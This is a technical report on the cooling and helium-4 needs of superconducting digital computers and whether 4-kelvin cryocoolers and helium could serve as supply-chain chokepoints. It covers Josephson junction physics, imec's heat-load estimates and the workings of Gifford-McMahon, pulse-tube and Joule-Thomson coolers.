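# 4-kelvin cryocoolers and helium-4 as inputs to superconducting digital computing

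## Why superconducting computers need 4 kelvin and helium

Superconducting digital computers run non-quantum logic on circuits that conduct electricity without resistance. The metals in those circuits lose their resistance only when they are very cold, so the machines work at about 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. (The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero and uses steps the size of a Celsius degree. Room temperature is about 293 K.) IBM ran a large program to develop these computers until 1983 and then gave up, while silicon chips kept improving. Interest has come back because AI data centers use so much electricity that circuits that use very little might be worth having, even with the cost of running the refrigerator.

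Keeping a superconducting computer at 4 K requires a cooling machine and helium-4, the common form of helium, which circulates inside the machine. The machine can be a cryocooler, a small closed-cycle refrigerator that removes up to roughly 10 watts of heat at 4 K, or a refrigeration plant, an industrial installation that removes about 100 watts to tens of kilowatts. Some governments have restricted exports of certain cryocoolers since 2024, and a helium shortage began in 2026. A chokepoint is a supply-chain stage that few actors control and buyers cannot soon replace, so withholding it stops or delays the product. Could a government use coolers or helium as a chokepoint to limit who builds superconducting computers?

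### Superconductivity and the Josephson junction

In a copper wire, moving electrons keep colliding with vibrating atoms and impurities. These collisions cause electrical resistance, which turns some of the electrical energy into heat. Below a certain temperature, called the critical temperature, the electrons in some metals join into pairs, and the pairs move together in a single collective state. Breaking a pair takes a minimum amount of energy, and in a cold enough metal the vibrating atoms rarely supply that much, so a steady current flows without loss.

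Much of a conventional processor's power goes to moving information between logic and memory rather than to the operations themselves, according to imec, a Belgian semiconductor research institute with the best-documented program in superconducting digital computing. Superconducting wires eliminate most of that power use.

Superconducting wires also rule out the usual way of representing a bit. Conventional chips represent ones and zeros as high and low voltages, but a steady current in a wire without resistance produces no voltage drop. Superconducting logic instead uses magnetic flux (roughly, the amount of magnetic field passing through an area). A closed superconducting ring can hold flux only in whole multiples of a fixed unit, the flux quantum, so one quantum in the ring can stand for a one and an empty ring for a zero. The current that maintains the flux circulates indefinitely without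 a power supply.

Computing requires moving flux into and out of the ring through a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a thin barrier of non-superconducting material. Electron pairs can cross the barrier without any voltage as long as the current stays below a threshold called the critical current. When the current exceeds that threshold, the junction switches, letting one flux quantum through and producing a voltage pulse across the barrier that lasts about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second).

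The energy of one switching event is roughly the critical current multiplied by the flux quantum:

E ≈ I_c × Φ₀, where Φ₀ = h/2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers

Here h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. A junction with a critical current of 10 microamperes therefore dissipates about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which matches imec's figure. At 100 microamperes, typical of older fabrication processes, the energy dissipated is ten times larger.

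### Why the circuits run at 4 kelvin

Niobium, the metal in most superconducting circuits so far, has a critical temperature of about 9.2 K. The circuits would work badly at 9 K, although running them there would be easier than at 4 K. Just below the critical temperature, few electrons have paired up, so each junction's critical current is small and changes sharply with slight warming. A processor needs huge numbers of junctions that all switch at predictable currents.

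The leftover unpaired electrons also cause losses, because they absorb energy from fast signals even though a steady current flows without resistance. Their number is roughly proportional to e^(−1.76 T_c/T), where T_c is the critical temperature and T the operating temperature. For niobium, that factor is about 2% at 4.2 K and more than 13% at 8 K. Designers therefore prefer to operate at or below about half the critical temperature, which is about 4.6 K for niobium.

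Heat also causes errors directly. The typical energy of random thermal motion at 4.2 K is about 6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a switching energy of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules is about 350 times larger. At room temperature the ratio would be about five, and junctions would constantly flip at random. *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic* (Johnson, 2026) notes that a lower critical current saves energy, but thermal errors limit how low it can go, typically to tens of microamperes. Leonard Johnson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, describes this trade-off in slides he presented in October 2025. Much of the energy advantage comes from the low temperature, so even a room-temperature superconductor, if someone found one, would not give the same savings without cooling.

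Newer circuits use niobium titanium nitride, a compound with a higher critical temperature. Richard Rouse of imec puts that temperature above 13 K in his slides from the same conference, *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2026). imec chose the compound mainly for manufacturing reasons rather than to run its circuits warmer. By Rouse's comparison, niobium circuits tolerate only about 200 °C during fabrication, while the nitride withstands more than 420 °C, enough for standard silicon factory processes. It also allows much finer wires. imec still quotes the performance of its wiring at 4.2 K.

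A nitride circuit with a critical temperature of 14 K could run warmer, at about 6.4 K, if its designer kept the same ratio of operating to critical temperature as niobium has at 4.2 K. That would save electricity, but the circuit would still need helium.

### Why helium

This kind of refrigerator compresses a gas, releases the heat of compression at room temperature, and then expands the gas to cool it. The gas has to stay fluid at the coldest point, or it freezes and blocks the machine. At 4 K every substance except helium is solid. Helium-4 boils at 4.2 K at atmospheric pressure. Hydrogen, the next candidate, boils at about 20 K and freezes at 14 K. Neon freezes at about 25 K and nitrogen at 63 K. Helium atoms attract each other so weakly that at normal pressure the liquid never freezes, however cold it gets.

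Buyers of most industrial materials can turn to an inferior substitute, but helium has none here until the circuits themselves can run above 14 K. Some superconductors have far higher critical temperatures, including copper-oxide ceramics that work above the boiling point of nitrogen, but nobody has made junctions from them that are uniform enough for a large processor. Refrigerators that magnetize and demagnetize certain solids generally deliver little cooling near 4 K, and they usually start from a stage that a helium machine has already cooled.

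Helium is also chemically inert, so it does not react with the devices it cools (SiliconANGLE, *Superconducting chip startup Snowcap Compute reels in $23M*, 2025).

Helium can cool a chip in two ways. The simplest in a laboratory is a bath of liquid helium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) describes a test of superconducting memory circuits in which scientists mounted chips 5 millimeters square on a long pole and lowered them into a container of liquid helium. The liquid carries heat away by boiling, and the helium is lost unless the laboratory captures the vapor. The alternative is a closed-cycle cooler, which recirculates the same helium and can cool the chip without immersing it in liquid. Johnson lists operation in a closed-cycle cryocooler at 4 K as a standard property of superconducting electronics. A computer cooled this way needs helium only to fill the system and replace leaks.

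### The difference from quantum computers

People often confuse superconducting digital computers with quantum computers, many of which also contain Josephson junctions. Imec's explainer adds to the confusion by at one point calling the flux quantum in a ring a "quantum bit", a term that there refers to an ordinary bit whose size quantum physics fixes. The qubits of a quantum computer can hold combinations of zero and one, and the calculation depends on preserving those combinations.

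Superconducting qubits need far lower temperatures than superconducting logic. A qubit typically changes state by absorbing or emitting a microwave photon at around 5 gigahertz, whose energy equals the typical thermal energy at 0.24 K. At 4 K, thermal energy would far exceed the photon's. Builders therefore keep qubits at around 10 to 20 millikelvin, a few hundred times colder than superconducting logic.

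A dilution refrigerator gets them there. It is the chandelier of gold-colored plates and wires shown in Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026). It runs on a mixture of helium-4 and helium-3, a lighter isotope with one fewer neutron. Inside the coldest chamber, the mixture separates into a layer of nearly pure helium-3 and a layer that is mostly helium-4. Helium-3 atoms absorb heat as they cross from the first layer into the second, and pumps keep them moving.

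Helium-3 is extremely rare in nature. Most of the supply comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments have made for nuclear weapons. The scarcity of helium-3 is a problem for quantum computing, but superconducting logic at 4 K does not need it.

Superconducting logic could supply the control electronics that qubits need, operating at the 4 K level of the refrigerator that cools the qubits. I-Connect007's *Successful Demonstration of a Superconducting Circuit for Qubit Control* covers one such circuit, which its developers tested in liquid helium at 4.2 K.

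### How far the technology has come

No data-center-scale superconducting computer exists, and nobody sells a smaller one. In *The Cold Computers*, the pseudonymous blogger fafi25, an outsider, guesses that the first systems will arrive in the early to mid-2030s, which fits the developers' own schedules.

imec has published the most ambitious design, a stack of about 100 boards the size of a shoebox that would do the work of a large AI supercomputer. Its performance and energy figures are calculations. The hardware is at the stage of small test circuits, and at the 2026 Applied Superconductivity Conference imec presented its densest so far. According to Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density*, the circuit has three layers of wiring and 3.8 million junctions per square centimeter, with wires as narrow as 30 nanometers. That is real progress. It is also about a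 hundredth of the density in Rouse's slides, which give 4 million junctions per square *millimeter* for logic and memory.

Rouse's roadmap ends in 2030 with five to seven layers of wiring and with packaging that stacks superconducting boards. Before then, imec has to deal with stray magnetic flux, which can get stuck in a superconducting film as it cools and upset nearby junctions. *Advancements in NbTiN based circuits for Superconducting Digital Logic* (2025) reports on structures that trap the flux where it does no harm.

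Snowcap Compute, a California startup, is trying to turn this work into a product. Its founders include Anna and Quentin Herr, who worked on superconducting computing at imec and at the defense company Northrop Grumman. It launched in June 2025 with $23 million in seed funding. The launch statement gives no operating temperature, but an unofficial copy of the company's website lists 4.5 K, and SiliconANGLE reports that Snowcap plans to use standard helium-powered cooling equipment. According to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025), the company planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the chip.

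Great Sky, a company in Boulder, Colorado, is developing superconducting circuits that implement analog neural networks and communicate by single photons, so they are not superconducting logic in the sense used here. They would still add to demand for cryogenic refrigerators. The company announced a $14 million seed round in March 2026 and, on December 1, a partnership with imec, which has also invested in it, to develop proof-of-concept chips.

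Governments have paid for much of the underlying work. The US Defense Department funds Lincoln Laboratory's fabrication line, which makes chips with eight niobium layers for its own and outside research groups. Johnson's slides show a shift register (a simple chain of storage cells) with about a million junctions, and a nine-chip Northrop Grumman assembly from C3, a program of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The Energy Department and the Army have also supported imec's work.

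Japan's strength is in circuits that save energy by changing state gradually instead of abruptly. Johnson cites a multiplier that Yokohama National University demonstrated in 2025, with 1,624 junctions on a chip of 1.6 by 2.5 millimeters. It uses about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per multiplication at a clock rate of 1 gigahertz. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has run its own program, and the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2018 that its budget was 1 billion yuan (about $145 million).

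Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, which Johnson uses as his comparison, contain 208 billion transistors. Junctions and transistors do not correspond one to one, but a million junctions is still far fewer. Memory is another weakness. Niketh Nair, who worked on the Oak Ridge circuits, warned that existing types of cryogenic memory rely on an unstable mechanism that may fail as the circuits grow. Laboratories keep producing better memory cells. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes one that flips a bit for about five times the theoretical minimum energy, but it is only a single bit. imec's roadmap avoids part of the problem by placing conventional memory chips on a separate stage at 77 K, where nitrogen is liquid and cooling is much cheaper. Only the components that remain at 4 K need the coldest refrigeration, and because no full machine has run, the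 amount they need has to be estimated from designs.

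## How much cooling a data-center-scale machine would need

imec's shoebox-sized supercomputer would release about 1 kilowatt of heat at 4 K, roughly as much as a toaster. Running it would take about 500 kilowatts of electricity, most of it for refrigeration. The heat that the refrigerator must remove at 4 K is called the cold load, and it determines what kind of refrigerator the machine needs and how much helium goes into it. Estimates of the cold load, which rest on designs and on measurements of small circuits, disagree by a factor of ten or more.

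### The electricity cost of a watt at 4 K

A refrigerator takes in heat Q_c at a cold temperature T_c, uses work W, and releases heat Q_h = Q_c + W into surroundings at temperature T_h. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy from falling, so Q_h/T_h must be at least as large as Q_c/T_c. Together these give:

W / Q_c ≥ (T_h − T_c) / T_c

The Carnot limit is the minimum number of watts of electricity needed to remove one watt of heat. With surroundings at 300 K, it is about 70 W/W at 4.2 K and 66 W/W at 4.5 K. Running a nitride circuit at 6.4 K would lower it to about 46 W/W. At 77 K, where imec would keep its main memory, the limit is only 2.9 W/W.

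Real refrigerators use several times more power than the Carnot limit. The power they use per watt of heat removed, called the specific power, equals the Carnot limit divided by the fraction of Carnot that the machine achieves. A refrigerator at 20% of Carnot needs 70 / 0.2 = 350 W/W at 4.2 K. Large plants achieve a much higher fraction than small cryocoolers, so a large computer needs less power per watt of cooling than a small one.

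Anna and Quentin Herr included this effect in *Superconducting Digital Computing* (2021), slides from their time at imec. They assumed 5,500 W/W for a 10-petaflop machine (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second) and 250 W/W for a 100-exaflop machine, which is 10,000 times faster. Those figures correspond to 1.3% and 28% of Carnot efficiency. They calculated that the small machine would use one-seventh as much power as an equivalent Nvidia system, and the large one 1/160 as much.

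Other researchers often assume a fixed cooling overhead. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) uses 300 W/W for a brain-inspired chip and calls that figure intentionally exaggerated. But it is slightly lower than the 325 W/W that imec assumes for exaflop machines, and a single chip on its own small cryocooler would need far more. In Johnson's more cautious comparison, a superconducting four-bit multiplier uses about 100,000 times less energy than a conventional one without cooling and about 100 times less with cooling included, which implies roughly 1,000 W/W.

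### imec's design study

Imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* (June 2024) gives the 500-kilowatt figure. The 100-board stack would perform 20 exaflops in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. TechRadar's *Tech giant you've probably never heard of* gives the stack's dimensions as 20 by 20 by 12 centimeters. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, peaks at about 1 petaflop in BF16, so the stack would match the peak speed of about 20,000 H100s.

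Those 20,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts at 700 watts each, 28 times as much as the stack. Counting the rest of the servers and their cooling would widen the gap, but imec's claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency still looks high. Its figure of more than 100 trillion operations per second per watt also looks high, since 20 exaflops divided by 500 kilowatts gives 40 trillion. Reaching the higher figure requires 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros, which together raise the nominal speed to 80 exaflops.

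imec pairs the 500 kilowatts with 1 kilowatt of heat at the cold end, or 500 W/W. In the same month, Perumkunnil, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Superconducting Array of Arrays for Acceleration of Transformers*, presented imec work that assumed 325 W/W, the same value as Herr and Herr's. Perhaps imec became more conservative about refrigeration, or perhaps the extra 175 kilowatts covers other equipment, such as the memory at 77 K. The article does not break the total down.

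If all 500 kilowatts went to the 4 K refrigerator, the cold load it could support would depend heavily on the specific power:

| Specific power | Cold load that 500 kW supports |
|---|---|
| 70 W/W (Carnot limit at 4.2 K) | 7.1 kW |
| 250 W/W (Herr and Herr, 100 exaflops) | 2 kW |
| 325 W/W (Herr and Herr; Perumkunnil and colleagues) | 1.5 kW |
| 500 W/W (imec's design study) | 1 kW |
| 5,500 W/W (Herr and Herr, 10 petaflops) | 91 W |

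A stack of this kind therefore needs one large refrigerator. Hundreds of small ones would use several megawatts to do the same job. imec describes the cooling as commercially available cryocoolers the size of three server racks. In their slides, Herr and Herr name Linde, an industrial gas company, as the supplier and put the price at $2 million. At 1 kilowatt, such a machine counts as a refrigeration plant in this report.

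### Where the heat at 4 K comes from

Most AI arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Each such step counts as two operations. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) gives about 8,000 junctions for the circuit that does this in imec's design. If each junction switches once per step and dissipates 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, a step dissipates 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. At 20 exaflops, the heat from switching is then 1.6 kilowatts. Many junctions stay idle in any given step, so if a third of them switch, the heat is about 0.5 kilowatts. imec's total of 1 kilowatt is plausible on these assumptions.

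The energy per switch is much less certain than the design study suggests. Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil (2025), in *System Modeling for Advanced AI Superconducting Hardware*, give 0.2 attojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), ten times imec's usual figure. A critical current of 100 microamperes instead of 10 would account for the difference. Perumkunnil and colleagues give 290 attojoules but may have meant 0.29. A single junction at the cold end cannot use 290 attojoules, because their own efficiency figure leaves only about 60 for a whole arithmetic operation.

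Herr and Herr list an older niobium circuit with 1,600 devices that used 2.5 microwatts at 12 gigahertz, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per device per clock cycle. At that rate, the arithmetic in a 20-exaflop machine would release about 10 kilowatts of heat. imec's cold load therefore depends on junctions that need several times less energy than those in the niobium circuit, and on circuits that keep most of their junctions idle.

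Slower circuits could need less cooling. The Yokohama multiplier in Johnson's slides uses hundreds of times less energy per multiplication than imec's 8,000-junction circuit would, although it is a smaller multiplier. It runs at 1 gigahertz instead of 30, so a machine built that way would need about 30 times as many circuits to do the same amount of work per second.

Most of the chip area is superconducting memory, which uses no energy until a processor reads or writes it. In *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics* (2026), Holmes, who chairs the international team that writes the technology roadmap for cryogenic electronics, estimates that imec's design needs about 5 × 10¹¹ junctions, nearly all of them in memory. His count covers one of Kundu and colleagues' boards, with 64 processors and 48 network units, so a full stack would need about a hundred times as many. At 10 watts per board and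 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per switch, only about 3% of the junctions could switch in each clock cycle.

Early superconducting logic ran on steady currents fed in parallel to every junction. Holmes estimates that the oldest logic family runs about 19,000 devices per ampere, so 5 × 10¹¹ junctions would need 26 million amperes. No set of wires could carry that much current into a cold box. imec's logic instead runs on alternating current that circulates in a resonant network on the cold side, so the supply only has to replace the energy the network loses. Herr and Herr project that 89% of the delivered power will reach the logic. The other 11% becomes heat, adding about 12% to the heat load from switching.

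Machines that still need steady current face a limit that no choice of metal can avoid. A thick wire conducts more heat from the warm end, and a thin one has more resistance and heats itself. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, in nearly fixed proportion, so the best compromise gives the same minimum heat for almost any of them:

Q_min ≈ (2π/√3) × (k_B T_hot / e) × I

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, e the charge of an electron and I the current. *Universal Minimum Heat Leak on Low-Temperature Metallic Electrical Leads* puts this at 90 milliwatts per ampere for leads running from room temperature. In the paper's example, a chip that dissipates only 2 milliwatts needs about 1 ampere, so its leads bring in 45 times as much heat as the chip produces. The chip's cryocooler can remove 100 milliwatts at 4 K. Attaching the leads to the cooler's 60 K stage on the way down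 reduces the heat reaching 4 K to about 15 milliwatts per ampere.

Wires that carry signals also carry heat. In *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute* (2025), Yogendra Joshi, a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, calls this "the curse of interconnects" and warns that it limits how much power is left for computing. Holmes cites a heat load of 31 milliwatts at 4 K for each 10-gigabit-per-second coaxial cable from room temperature, a figure from a study of quantum-computer control.

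Each imec board would exchange 30 terabytes per second with its main memory. Connecting it to memory at room temperature would take 24,000 coaxial cables, which would bring about 740 watts of heat into each board. The whole stack is supposed to release 1,000 watts. Placing the memory at 77 K avoids this heat load. Kundu and colleagues connect the two stages with 30,000 thin copper wires on a strip of glass. From the dimensions they give, the copper has a total cross-section of about 0.37 square millimeters and a length of 30 millimeters, so it should conduct somewhat less than 1 watt into each board, or under 100 watts for 100 boards.

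That estimate is for the baseline link of 0.47 terabytes per second per processor. The performance results in the same paper are based on 16 terabytes per second, 34 times as much. If engineers reached that rate by adding wires of the same kind, the wires could conduct 10 to 30 watts of heat per board, more than the board's entire heat budget. Sending faster signals on each wire would avoid some of that heat, but Perumkunnil and colleagues list both the 77 K link and the links to room temperature as work still to do.

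**Radiation and supports.** The shoebox-sized stack has a surface of about 0.18 square meters. A shield at 77 K around it would radiate less than half a watt onto it. Without the shield, room-temperature surroundings would radiate about 80 watts. Because the stack is so small, its supporting struts should add a few watts at most.

For the whole 20-exaflop stack, the budget looks roughly like this:

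| Source of heat at 4 K | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at imec's energy per switch | 0.5–1.6 kW |
| Arithmetic, at the energy of the older niobium circuit | about 10 kW |
| Memory at 4 K | no published figure; depends on how often processors use it |
| Losses in power delivery | about 12% of the switching heat |
| Copper links to the 77 K memory | under 100 W at baseline bandwidth |
| Radiation and supports | a few watts |

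Switching produces most of the heat in a large machine, but in a small one, heat from wires and fittings can use up most of the cooling before any switching occurs. *Efficient Superconductor Arithmetic Logic Unit for Ultra-Fast Computing* (2023) describes a test on a cryocooler that could remove 500 milliwatts at its coldest stage. A copper-braid link added to dampen vibration halved the available cooling to 250 milliwatts, and heat from the currents in the bias wires used up some of the remainder.

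The memory at 77 K could add a lot to the machine's electricity use, though it does not add to the heat load at 4 K. Conventional memory chips typically use several picojoules per bit delivered. Even at 2 picojoules, 100 boards exchanging data at the full 30 terabytes per second would release 48 kilowatts at 77 K. Removing that heat at 10 W/W would take another 480 kilowatts, about as much as imec allows for the entire machine. Cold memory chips are more efficient than warm ones and would rarely run at full speed, so the actual figure may be much lower. Nitrogen can cool this stage, so the extra load would not require more helium.

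### What imec simulated and what it built

Kundu and colleagues based their design on devices imec had made, including wires 50 to 600 nanometers wide, junctions 210 to 500 nanometers across, and capacitors of similar size. The junctions and capacitors varied by less than 2% across a 300-millimeter wafer. The arithmetic units, the memory, the processors, and the board that carries 64 processors at 2.45 petaflops each exist only as models. The researchers had checked their performance software against real GPUs but had no superconducting system to check it against.

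In the simulation, one board trained language models 3.5 to 4.4 times faster than 64 H100s and ran them 9 to 11 times faster. Both results depend on the higher memory bandwidth. The baseline is only a seventh of an H100's. A response from a model with 405 billion parameters took 0.52 seconds with 32 terabytes per second per processor, but 8.8 seconds with 0.5, which is close to the baseline. That slowdown would probably erase the board's advantage in running models. *Implications of Full-System Modeling for Superconducting Architectures*, a talk at the PMBS workshop on performance modeling, reached a similar conclusion with a separate model. It found gains of up to 24 times for heavy arithmetic, limited by conventional memory, and little benefit for general-purpose processors.

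The published specifications are also not fully consistent. A processor with 400,000 arithmetic units of 8,000 junctions each needs 3.2 billion junctions, but at the planned density, the 144-square-millimeter chip holds only about 0.6 billion. imec could stack several chips to make up the difference, or the units may be smaller than stated. Each processor could also turn out to be slower than specified.

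The design assumes 16 layers of wiring, more than twice as many as Rouse's roadmap reaches by 2030. Kundu and colleagues left the breakdown of power consumption to future work. The 1-kilowatt cold load is therefore a target derived from device physics, and no one has measured the heat from a processor of this kind.

### The claim of a 50-watt processor and a 100-watt cooler

Press coverage of Snowcap has made the cooling look much easier. In *Snowcap raises $23m for super cooled computing*, Flaherty described a 50-watt processor paired with a 100-watt cooling system. If the processor released 50 watts at 4.5 K, even a perfect refrigerator would need 3.3 kilowatts to remove that heat. A refrigerator that used 325 to 500 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed would need 16 to 25 kilowatts, far more than the 1,200 watts Flaherty gives for a next-generation GPU.

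The 50-watt figure is rounded from 48 watts, which is 1,200 watts divided by Snowcap's claimed 25-fold efficiency gain. According to The Star, that gain already accounts for the energy used in cooling. The 48 watts would therefore have to power both the chip and its share of the refrigerator, so the chip could release only about 0.1 to 0.15 watts at 4.5 K. imec's design implies almost the same figure, 0.12 watts for a 2.45-petaflop processor.

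The 100-watt figure seems to be a different kind of misreading. Flaherty presents it as the power consumption of cooling technology from PsiQuantum, a company that builds light-based quantum computers and shares an investor with Snowcap. In an announcement about its work at SLAC, a US accelerator laboratory, PsiQuantum (2023) promised "over 100 watts of cooling capacity at 2 Kelvin". This is the rate of heat removal, which requires at least 15 kilowatts of electricity. A refrigerator that removed 100 watts at 4.5 K could serve several hundred of Snowcap's processors, perhaps a thousand, and the 48-watt figure could be right only if that many chips shared one refrigerator.

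### Three cases

Cold loads of 10 watts, 1 kilowatt and 10 kilowatts cover the range from a small server to a large AI data center.

| Cold load | Type of cooling | BF16 computing | Equivalent in H100s, by peak speed | Electricity for 4 K cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W | one or more cryocoolers | 10–200 petaflops | 10–200 | about 20–55 kW |
| 1 kW | small refrigeration plant | 1–20 exaflops | 1,000–20,000 | about 325–500 kW |
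| 10 kW | large refrigeration plant | 10–200 exaflops | 10,000–200,000 | about 2.5–3.3 MW |

The top of each computing range is based on imec's figure of 20 exaflops per kilowatt, scaled up or down. The bottom is based on 1 exaflop per kilowatt, which comes from a slide by Herr and Herr, though another of their slides gives 20 exaflops for the same power. The older niobium circuit would give about 2 exaflops per kilowatt, which is near the bottom. Until someone measures a complete processor, the lower half of each range is the safer guess.

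An older government estimate appears even less favorable. IARPA's *Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3) Program* cites studies suggesting 1 petaflop for about 25 kilowatts and 100 petaflops for about 200 kilowatts, including coolers. The larger machine would deliver one-eightieth as much performance per watt as imec's. The two estimates are closer than this ratio suggests, because supercomputer ratings normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, and a 64-bit multiplier needs roughly 40 times as much circuitry as a BF16 one.

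The 10-watt case corresponds to a single imec board. It is the least certain in practice, because a few watts of heat from cables and supports would take up a large share of the cooling. It also has the worst specific power. The 1-kilowatt case corresponds to the full shoebox. The 10-kilowatt case could be ten shoeboxes, or one whose junctions are no more efficient than the older niobium circuit. Only this case could rival the largest AI clusters of 2025, which had more than 100,000 chips.

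Existing plants provide enough cooling for the largest case. SLAC has two that each remove 18 kilowatts at 4.5 K. *A cryogenic cooling plant for the world's first utility-scale quantum computer* (Decker, Zinzius and Stiasny, 2025) describes a 36-kilowatt plant that Linde has agreed to deliver to PsiQuantum in Brisbane, Australia.

The chips are much further from being ready. Today's largest circuits have a million junctions, enough for only about 125 of the 400,000 arithmetic units in one imec processor. Holmes estimates that each of the design's memory chips needs about 500 million junctions. If manufacturers doubled the number of junctions per circuit every year, a pace he calls challenging, they would reach 500 million around 2034.

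## How small 4 K cryocoolers work and why they contain rare earths

A single board of imec's design would release about 10 watts of heat at 4 K, slightly more than the largest cryocooler from Sumitomo Heavy Industries can remove. Sumitomo, a Japanese engineering group, is a leading maker of these cryocoolers, and hospitals with MRI scanners are among the main users. Besides helium, the coolers generally contain small beads of holmium, erbium or gadolinium compounds. Those three metals come mainly from China.

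### The Gifford-McMahon cycle

The most common 4 K cryocooler uses a cycle that William Gifford and Howard McMahon developed in the late 1950s. A compressor stands outside the cold chamber and gives off heat to water or air. Flexible lines carry helium between the compressor and the cold head, a stepped metal cylinder about half a meter tall whose tip cools the chip.

Inside the cylinder slides a displacer, which looks like a piston but does not compress anything. Gas can flow from one end of the cylinder to the other through the regenerator, a packed bed that is usually inside the displacer, so the pressure is nearly the same at both ends. Moving the displacer only shifts gas between the warm end and the cold end. One cycle goes like this:

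1. The compressor raises the helium from about 0.8 to 2.1 megapascals (8 to 21 times atmospheric pressure) and removes the heat that this produces.
2. With the displacer at the cold end, a valve opens and high-pressure helium fills the warm end.
3. The displacer moves to the warm end and pushes the gas through the regenerator into the cold end. The bed is still cold from the previous cycle, so it absorbs heat from the gas on the way.
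4. The valve shuts off the supply and opens the line back to the compressor. The pressure drops, and the helium in the cold end expands, cools, and absorbs heat from whatever is attached to the tip.
5. The displacer returns to the cold end and pushes the helium out through the regenerator. The gas picks up the heat it left there and leaves at close to room temperature, and the bed is cold again.

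Terada, Mamiya and colleagues report these pressures in *Innovative Cryogenic Cooling Material Using Spin Frustration from Abundant Elements* for a small Sumitomo cooler that repeated the cycle 1.2 times a second.

For an ideal gas and a perfect regenerator, the cooling power is:

Q ≈ f × (p_high − p_low) × V

Here f is the number of cycles per second and V is the volume the displacer sweeps at the cold end. At the pressures above, the formula predicts about 1.6 watts per cubic centimeter of swept volume, but the entire test cooler produced about 0.1 watts at 4.2 K. Heat that gets past the regenerator uses up much of the cooling. Helium near 4 K is also far from an ideal gas, and expanding it absorbs less heat than the formula predicts.

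### Why the coolers have two stages

No regenerator returns all the heat it takes in. Helium gives up about 5.2 joules per gram for each degree it cools, so a flow of 1 gram per second gives up about 1,540 watts between 300 K and 4 K. If 1% of that heat got past the regenerator, about 15 watts would reach the cold end, more than any of these coolers can remove.

Makers therefore put two cylinders in series, with a regenerator in each. In Terada and colleagues' cooler, the first stage covers 300 K to 35 K and the second covers 35 K to 4 K. Over the second range, the same flow gives up only about 160 watts of heat, so a 1% loss is 1.6 watts. The second stage is also narrower and handles less gas.

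The first stage also cools a metal shield around the 4 K parts and intercepts heat coming down wires and supports. Thermal radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so a shield at 40 K radiates about 3,000 times less than a wall at room temperature. Removing heat also takes less power at 40 K, where the Carnot limit is 6.5 W/W, than at 4.2 K, where it is 70 W/W. SHI Cryogenics Group's *Cryocooler Product Catalogue* lists capacities for Sumitomo's largest Gifford-McMahon unit, the RDE-418D4, of 50 watts at 50 K for the first stage and 2 watts at 4.2 K for the second, on 60-hertz power.

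### Pulse tubes

A displacer moving at the cold end wears out and shakes the chip. A pulse tube cooler replaces it with a tube of gas. The cooler still has a compressor, a valve and a regenerator, but no solid part moves at the cold end.

The regenerator connects to the cold end of the tube. At the tube's warm end, a narrow opening leads to a reservoir. When the valve lets in high-pressure helium, the gas flows through the regenerator and compresses the gas already in the tube, heating it. Some of this hot gas flows through a heat exchanger at the warm end, where it releases heat, and then through the opening into the reservoir. The valve then connects the regenerator to the low-pressure line. The gas left in the tube expands, and the part nearest the cold end comes back out colder than it went in. It absorbs heat from the load before it returns through the regenerator.

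The narrow opening delays the flow, so most of the gas moves toward the warm end while the pressure is high and toward the cold end while the pressure is low. With the wrong timing, the gas would move back and forth but cool very little. The gas in the middle of the tube never leaves it and does the job of the solid displacer in the other design.

Low vibration can also save cooling, since a chip on a quiet cooler may not need a damping link like the copper braid in the arithmetic-unit test. But pulse tubes usually have to stand with the cold end down, because warm gas would otherwise rise through the tube and carry heat to the cold end. SHI Cryogenics Group advertises its Gifford-McMahon models as working in any orientation. Pulse tubes also use more electricity than Gifford-McMahon coolers per watt of cooling at 4 K. Moving a pulse tube's valve to a separate housing reduces vibration further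 but lowers cooling power, from 1.0 to 0.9 watts for one model in the catalogue.

### Adding a Joule-Thomson stage

The largest of these small coolers expand a steady stream of helium through a narrow opening at their coldest point, instead of using a regenerator there. Below roughly 40 K, this expansion cools the gas through the Joule-Thomson effect. Helium atoms weakly attract one another, so they lose some of their energy of motion as they move apart. In warmer helium, repulsion between colliding atoms outweighs the attraction, and expansion heats the gas. Something else therefore has to cool the helium first.

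Sumitomo's RJT-100 precools its helium with an RDE-418D4 Gifford-McMahon cooler, as *Lineup of High Capacity 4K JT Cryocoolers* (Nagai and Sasazaki, 2024) describes. A second compressor sends the helium through four heat exchangers and past the Gifford-McMahon cooler, and the gas then expands through a fixed opening. Part of it liquefies and boils at 4.2 K as it absorbs heat from the load. Boiling a gram of helium takes about 21 joules, so removing 9 watts of heat requires boiling about 0.4 grams per second.

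The cold tip's temperature hardly fluctuates because boiling happens at a fixed temperature. Nagai and Sasazaki measured a swing of about 4 millikelvin, 1/165 of the swing in their company's Gifford-McMahon cooler, which implies that the Gifford-McMahon cooler swings by about 0.66 K. A Josephson junction's critical current changes with temperature, so a processor on a plain Gifford-McMahon cooler would need something with a large heat capacity between the tip and the chip.

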